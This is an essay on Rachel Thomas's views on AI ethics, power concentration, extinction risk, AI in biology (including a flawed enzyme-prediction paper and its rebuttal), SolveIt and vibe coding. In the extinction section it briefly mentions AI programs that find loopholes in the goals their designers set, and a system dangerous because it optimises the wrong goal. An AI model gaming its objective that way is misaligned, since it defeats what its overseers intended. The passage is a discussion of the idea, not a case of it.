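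Her main example is long COVID. Most studies at the time found that 20% to 40% of patients had symptoms for months, but a King's College study put the figure at 2% after 12 weeks. That study relied on a symptom-tracking app that many long-term patients had stopped using because it was frustrating and didn't account for their needs.

This is a flaw, but it would have to be enormous to explain the difference alone. If 200 of every 1,000 infected people have lasting symptoms, the figure would fall to 2% only if about 184 of those 200 quit the app and everyone else kept using it. Differences in how the studies chose patients and defined symptoms probably account for some of the gap, and Thomas does mention that estimates vary with study design.

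She has stayed wary since. In *"AI will cure cancer" misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024), she welcomed AI that finds promising drugs or detects Parkinson's disease from images of the retina, but doubted how much patients would benefit. In her talk *AI & medicine* (2025), she supported that doubt by noting that almost one in three patients with brain tumours had to see doctors at least five times before getting the right diagnosis. Software that reads brain scans accurately can't help patients whose doctors won't order a scan.

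### How AI concentrates power

Thomas made the general argument in *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* (2023), an edited transcript of a talk from late 2021. She published it after friends who had never cared about AI ethics began asking her about ChatGPT and its rivals. Her premises are roughly these:

1. An explanation is not enough. Someone whose bank refuses a loan asks why, but mostly wants to know what to change in order to get one. People also need a way to reverse a wrong decision.
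2. Organisations often leave that out. They automate to save money, and checking for errors costs money.
3. Equal accuracy does not make a system harmless. IBM's facial analysis was 99.7% accurate on light-skinned men and 65% on dark-skinned women. But when police use facial recognition to identify protesters, Thomas objects even if it works perfectly.
4. Automation makes a bad decision cheap to repeat. Under the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, the government went from issuing 20,000 welfare debts a year to 20,000 a week, many of them false.
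5. Responsibility disappears. The designer blames the policymaker, who can blame the people who installed the software, and everyone can blame the computer.
6. Predictions change what they predict. Police who go where an algorithm expects crime make more arrests there, and the arrests go back into the data.
7. The people harmed often notice first and have no way to make anyone listen, as in Arkansas and Myanmar.

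She concludes from these that machine learning often centralises power. She endorses the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri's advice to ask how a system shifts power, not only whether it is fair. She wants timely appeals, consultation with the people affected, and *contestability*, which means designing a system from the start so that people can challenge its results. She links this to fast.ai's preference for tools that work alongside people, which also led her to oppose AutoML.

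The sixth premise depends on how the police use the numbers. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one has 60 patrols and the other has 40. If each patrol makes one arrest, the first district records 60 arrests and the second records 40. If the police then assign patrols in proportion to arrests, the imbalance stays the same. If they instead move extra patrols each month to the district with more arrests, the gap widens until that district has nearly all of them.

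The argument applies well to what governments and large companies do to people with little money or influence. It is incomplete as an account of machine learning as a whole, because Thomas chose cases that were harmful. fast.ai is itself a counterexample, since it gave accountants and language researchers tools that only a few laboratories had been able to use. She allowed for such exceptions by writing "often", and in 2019 she had written that none of the problems was inherent to algorithms.

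### What she holds about extinction

The 2023 essay never mentions extinction, despite a title that seems to dismiss every other risk, but Thomas gave her views on the subject in two earlier pieces. In *Thoughts on OpenAI, reinforcement learning, and killer robots* (2017), she called artificial general intelligence (a machine with broadly human abilities) "a very long-term goal". She found it hard to empathise with Elon Musk's fixation on "killer robots in a very distant future". She had nothing against theoretical research, but doubted that $1 billion for OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning was the best use of money when nobody was spending similar sums on unemployment, inequality and biased algorithms. In "Five Things That Scare Me About AI", she agreed with experts who said that warnings about sentient robots were overblown and that other harms got too little attention.

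Thomas argues that these fears are exaggerated and draw money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. She doesn't argue in any of these pieces that AI could never cause human extinction, or estimate how likely it is. Howard and others, not Thomas, wrote two fast.ai posts in 2023 on extinction and AI safety. One of them, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, goes further than she did, conceding that a rogue AI might become more likely but denying that preventing one is a global priority.

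Her point about neglected harms doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives, but her case against OpenAI's spending depended partly on that timing, and that part has aged badly. She described reinforcement learning as teaching computers to beat Atari games, but five years later OpenAI used it to help train ChatGPT.

The phrase "killer robots" was also unfair to the other side. Two days after her post, and without addressing her, Quillette (2017) published an essay complaining that serious people who worry about AI safety never talk about cartoonish killer robots. A system can be dangerous without malice if it pursues the wrong goal very effectively. Thomas might have been expected to appreciate this point, since her metrics paper with Uminsky is about optimising the wrong target and discusses programs that find loopholes in the goals their designers set.

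A deeper disagreement is about who should have the technology. Scott Alexander argued against wide access in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written when OpenAI launched. He imagined a world that tries to stop any one country monopolising atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building one, and destroys itself within a week. If a single careless or malicious user could cause a catastrophe, spreading the technology makes things worse, however diverse its users are. Thomas usually replies that elite companies are not safer stewards, but this doesn't refute Alexander's argument, because the two claims could both be true.

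Other people treat the two concerns as compatible. In *The fight against AI datacenters is important* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the "greatest existential risk facing society today", a stronger claim than any Thomas made. *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, explains that the institute, best known for warning about catastrophic AI, has invited funding proposals on reducing concentrated power. People who work on extreme risks often have a different mechanism in mind from hers. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and AI might remove that need.

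The computer scientist Andy Konwinski comes closest to combining the two positions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and says he understands why people who fear this want to restrict access. But he objects that restricting access lets a handful of private companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems. He proposes a shared research commons with enough money to compete with those companies, though he doesn't want openness at all costs.

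## Why did she leave AI for immunology, and why did she come back?

Thomas's next post after San Francisco was as a professor of practice at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia. Universities give this title to people with professional experience rather than a conventional research career. She worked in QUT's Centre for Data Science and was an affiliate of ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making and society, according to Nickels (2023), in *ADM+S Affiliate recognised in 2023 Top 100 People in Artificial Intelligence*.

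No source gives exact dates for the appointment. Her slides carried QUT's name in late 2021, and Nickels still gave her the title in October 2023, nine months after she had gone back to university as a student. fast.ai's team page still listed the post in July 2026, but such pages go out of date, so this is weak evidence that she still held it. For example, Thomas's own site still described her as a master's student in April 2026, a month after she had written that the degree was finished.

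### Two accounts of leaving

In February 2023 Thomas wrote that immunology had captivated her as nothing had since she discovered machine learning. During 2022 she completed seven online courses and made more than 2,000 flashcards to learn the subject's many names, such as IL-12 and CD-34. She began a master's degree in January 2023. She meant to apply machine learning to immunology eventually, but wanted to understand the subject first because she thought machine learning specialists too often impose their tools on fields they barely know. fast.ai was also founded on respect for subject experts.

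She explained in later posts why this subject seemed urgent. In *AI and Immunology*, Thomas (2024) argued that climate change and habitat loss are making pandemics more likely by crowding species together, and that apparently mild infections can contribute to autoimmune disease, neurodegeneration and cancer. In October 2025 she gave the example of the Epstein-Barr virus, which researchers have linked to multiple sclerosis and six types of cancer. More than 90% of adults have it, so it can cause a great deal of illness even if it seriously harms only a small share of them.

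In August 2026 Thomas gave a different reason, saying that she had burnt out. Pushing back against companies with far more money, power and reach had exhausted her, and she hated watching AI move further in the direction she was resisting. So in 2023 she left the field and went back to school.

Both accounts can be true, since one is about what attracted her to immunology and the other is about what drove her away from AI. The burnout is harder to confirm, because it appears only in the later account, and in October 2025 she still described the AI work she had stepped back from as fulfilling. But people starting a new career rarely announce that the old one wore them out, so her silence in 2023 is only weak evidence against it. "Left the field" also slightly overstates the change, because she published her essay on AI and power in 2023, still had her QUT title that autumn, and wrote about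 AI in medicine throughout her studies.

The degree was a master's in microbiology and immunology. The host who introduced Thomas's talk *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine* (2025) to Swarthmore alumni said she was pursuing a PhD in microbiology, and Thomas did not correct the statement. Her website and her own accounts from 2023 and 2026 all describe a master's. Her only PhD is in mathematics, from Duke.

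### The enzyme paper

As a student, Thomas wrote about AI tools that search for antibiotics, analyze microscope slides and predict what immune cells will bind to. By her account, her most popular LinkedIn post was about a flawed AI paper. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes how a microbiologist found hundreds of errors in work published in a prestigious journal.

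The paper was about enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Biologists label what an enzyme does with an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, whose four parts run from general to specific. For example, malate dehydrogenase is 1.1.1.37, and lactate dehydrogenase, which does a similar job on a different substance, is 1.1.1.27. Sequencing a genome reveals the chain of amino acids that makes up each protein, but not what the protein does. Even in the heavily studied bacterium *E. coli*, about a quarter of the proteins have no precise known function.

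*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to predict an enzyme's EC number from its amino acid sequence. The researchers used 22 million enzymes from UniProt, a public protein database, covering 2,802 EC numbers. On enzymes held back for testing, the tool scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged across functions, compared with 0.54 for a standard program that looks for similar sequences. It also found a mistake in UniProt, which listed an enzyme from an alga as a lactate dehydrogenase. The tool predicted malate dehydrogenase, and a laboratory experiment confirmed this.

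Kim and colleagues then ran the tool on 1,569 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins, and it produced EC numbers for 464 of them. The three they tested in the laboratory all showed the predicted activity.

One of the three was a protein called YciO. The tool had predicted that it had the same function as a related protein, TsaC. Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, had studied YciO more than a decade earlier and knew that the prediction was wrong. *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC, even when it makes extra YciO. If the two proteins did the same job, the extra YciO would keep the cell alive.

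The laboratory result was genuine, but YciO's activity was tiny. At the same concentration, TsaC makes its product at 2,800 nanomoles per litre per minute and YciO at 0.14, 20,000 times slower. Evolution often duplicates a gene, and one copy then gradually takes on a new function. The resulting protein still looks like its relative and may keep a trace of the old activity, which a laboratory test can detect even if that activity does nothing useful in the cell.

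This one error led de Crécy-Lagard to check the rest. With five co-authors she went through 453 of the predictions individually, comparing each with published experiments, several databases and what is known of the protein's relatives. de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, sorted them as follows:

| Verdict | Predictions |
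|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already gave the function | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing UniProt entry | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong, because published evidence contradicts it | 119 |
| Wrong, because the tool repeated one label across unrelated proteins | 126 |

245 of the 453 predictions, or 54%, were wrong. Some errors would have been obvious to a specialist. The tool identified one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* doesn't produce. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none of them resembles that family and earlier experiments had shown that eight do something else. Many of the correct answers only repeated what was already known. In 121 cases UniProt gave exactly the same EC number, and 87% of those entries were already in the version that Kim and colleagues had used for training.

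Thomas's figures differ slightly because she worked from an earlier draft of the rebuttal. Her "hundreds of errors" is accurate, but the results already in UniProt were correct, and the mistake was presenting them as discoveries.

A good test score didn't prevent this, because the test was easier than the task. The held-out enzymes came from the same database as the training data, so most had well-labelled relatives there. The unknown *E. coli* proteins are unknown partly because they lack such relatives. A classifier also has to choose from the labels in its training data, so it cannot name a function nobody has described. When it has little evidence, it tends to choose common labels, which would explain the 12 histidine kinases. Thomas had written with Uminsky about the same problem, in which a metric stops tracking the goal outside its usual range.

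De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also found a possible warning sign of wrong predictions. They measured how much each position in a protein's sequence had influenced the tool, and found that a few positions stood out when the prediction was correct but hardly any did when it was wrong. A program could use this pattern to flag doubtful answers.

Thomas is somewhat hard on the original paper. She leaves out that Kim and colleagues had written that their predictions needed experimental confirmation and could serve as candidates for further review. Even according to the rebuttal, such tools are good at assigning known functions to closely related proteins.

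Her main complaint was about incentives. The AI paper appeared in *Nature Communications*, had 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research for online attention, while the correction was still an unpublished preprint when she wrote about it. A genetics journal published the correction seven weeks later, after several rejections elsewhere. Thomas asks how many other impressive papers would fail a similar check, which can't be answered from one case. But this correction depended heavily on luck, because Kim and colleagues chose a protein that de Crécy-Lagard had spent years on, and she happened to read the paper. Thomas, by then well into a microbiology degree, said she didn't have the expertise to judge the predictions herself.

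### The data nobody has collected

In *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, an interview Answer.AI published that March, Thomas (2026) said that many problems in biology and medicine need new kinds of measurement before AI can help solve them. She thinks people assume that these fields already have the data they need, and that a big enough model will turn it into breakthroughs. She also worries that AI is attracting money that laboratory research should get.

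Her example of success is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its designers relied on a public collection of protein structures that scientists began in the 1970s, when they sent data by post on magnetic tape, and on a prediction contest that had run since the 1990s. Her example of failure is the symptom-tracking app behind the low estimate of long COVID that she had criticised in 2021. Its menus had no options for brain fog or fatigue, so patients had to type in the same symptoms every day. Some researchers then assumed that patients who gave up on the app had recovered, so more users would not have made the data any better.

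Thomas also said that current AI interpolates between existing data points and so won't produce anything truly outside its training data. This is true of the enzyme classifier but too strong as a general rule. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, whose answers weren't in any training data. Her case for laboratory work still has support, because finding out what YciO does in a living cell requires an experiment, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof.

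### The return

Thomas decided to return to AI in 2025, probably late in the year. That October she still hoped to spend the next few decades applying machine learning to infections and chronic disease. By January 2026 she wrote that she worked at an AI company. Her August announcement that she had "just joined" an AI start-up therefore came more than six months after she began. On 20 October a notice titled "Update: I've returned to fast.ai" appeared in the archive of her site, its first entry in 11 months. The two announcements name different organisations but describe the same move, because fast.ai had been part of Answer.AI since 2024.

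She explained the decision to friends who, she said, all hate AI. She agrees with many of their complaints. AI-written text is flooding the internet, students hand in essays they didn't write, and volunteers who maintain free software have to sort through poor AI-generated contributions. She thinks most AI products for schools are terrible, and describes one AI-powered school that gives children machine-written passages and multiple-choice questions when they could be reading novels. But she also considers AI useful, and objects to the idea that the largest companies' version is the only one possible. She came back to work on AI in education, using tools that leave people to do their own thinking.

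This independence has limits. Thomas worries that the big AI labs could block small companies that build on their models, and cites Anthropic's plan to charge more for access through its programming tools than through its web app.

### How SolveIt works

She came back to work on SolveIt, a tool that Answer.AI offers with a course. It is named after *How to Solve It*, a 1945 book by the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya, who divided problem-solving into four stages. In *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue*, Whitaker (2025) demonstrated these stages on part of a programming puzzle. The task is to take a block of text with two numbers on each line, extract the first number from every line and sort the results.

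1. Understand the problem. The user works out what the puzzle asks and picks one small part of it.
2. Devise a plan. Here it is to split the text into lines, take the first number from each, and sort them.
3. Carry out the plan. The user writes a line or two of code, runs it and checks the output before going on. The second step should give 3, 4, 2, 1, 3, 3 and the third 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4. Only then does the user combine the pieces.
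4. Look back. The user asks whether there was a better way. An experienced programmer could have done it all in one line.

None of this requires AI. SolveIt adds a language model with access to the user's notes, code and results, so the user can ask for help with one step. Code the model suggests doesn't run until the user chooses to add it. A learning mode steers the model towards short hints rather than finished programs.

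SolveIt also lets users correct or delete the model's replies. A language model works by continuing the text in front of it, so if a conversation already contains several mistakes, the model is likely to make more, and arguing with it only adds to them. Once the user has fixed or removed a bad reply, the model continues from text without that mistake. Howard calls this way of working "dialog engineering".

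The first course, in late 2024, filled up within a day and had about 1,000 students. Whitaker reports that hundreds of users say it changed their lives, and links to a few hundred of their projects. But these users are keen volunteers, and nobody has compared what they learned with what similar people learn using an ordinary chatbot.

Thomas now writes about AI as an employee of the company that sells SolveIt, and she is open about this. When an audience member at the life sciences interview asked which AI tools were worth knowing about, she named SolveIt and called it her "biased answer".

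### Vibe coding and slot machines

Her new job matters most to how we read *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026). Vibe coding means getting AI to produce large amounts of complex code, often without anyone intending to read it. Howard had promoted SolveIt as basically the opposite, so Thomas was criticising the main alternative to her employer's product.

She begins with *flow*, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a task. He argued that flow requires a challenge that matches the person's skill and clear signs of how well they are doing. Gamblers can feel just as absorbed without either. On a modern slot machine, a player can bet 20 cents on many lines at once and win back 15. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays its victory music, and in studies, players' bodies react much as they do to a real win. Researchers call this a loss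 disguised as a win, and the absorption it produces "dark flow".

Thomas argues that vibe coding works in a similar way. Pages of new code feel like progress, but the programmer may not discover for weeks that the code has bugs or is impossible to change. The choices the AI offers also give people an exaggerated sense of control. She quotes the developer Armin Ronacher, who barely slept for two months while building tools with an AI agent, then realised he hardly used many of them.

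The gambling comparison explains well why programmers might overrate their results, but it doesn't show that they lose overall. A casino sets the odds so that players lose on average, however skilled they are, whereas a programmer can test the code, get better at giving instructions and switch to stronger models as they come out.

Thomas's numbers come from a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with it.

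This is strong evidence that programmers misjudge their own speed, so enthusiastic posts about productivity are not very reliable. It is weaker evidence against vibe coding, because the participants were experts improving mature software, where suggestions from a tool new to the code help least, and they were not generating whole programs without reading the code. Birchtree's blog reply, *The data has changed*, points out that METR itself said it had not shown that AI fails to speed up most developers. The tools also date from early 2025.

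More recent evidence suggests that programmers work faster with AI, though it doesn't replicate the experiment. In March 2026 programmers added more than 25,000 new packages to the main public collection of Python software, nearly double the number a year earlier. The count doesn't measure their quality, and Thomas's argument is that quantity misleads. But by late 2026 AI agents were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's 19% figure is no longer a useful estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed.

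Thomas also argues that people should not give up on their skills because of predictions, which she calls "pure guesswork". If they stop learning and the forecasts are wrong, they are stuck. She lists several that failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to replace radiologists by 2021. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code by late 2025. She also says Google's leaders expected all data scientists to be using architecture search by 2023, but this exaggerates Pichai's forecast.

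Hinton's forecast was badly wrong. Amodei's looks more early than wrong, since by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Thomas's summary in January, that "we have automated coding, but not software engineering", was already becoming harder to defend as agents took on longer tasks.

In August she went further and wrote that executives' claims about AI are so exaggerated that they "verge on fraud". She didn't name an executive or quote a claim. That is a poor verdict on the industry's leaders in 2026, a year when AI did things many experts had thought were decades away, though it surely fits some sales pitches. The one fraud case in her essay involves a much smaller company. The Los Angeles school district spent $3 million on its AI product, and prosecutors later charged its founder with fraud and identity theft.
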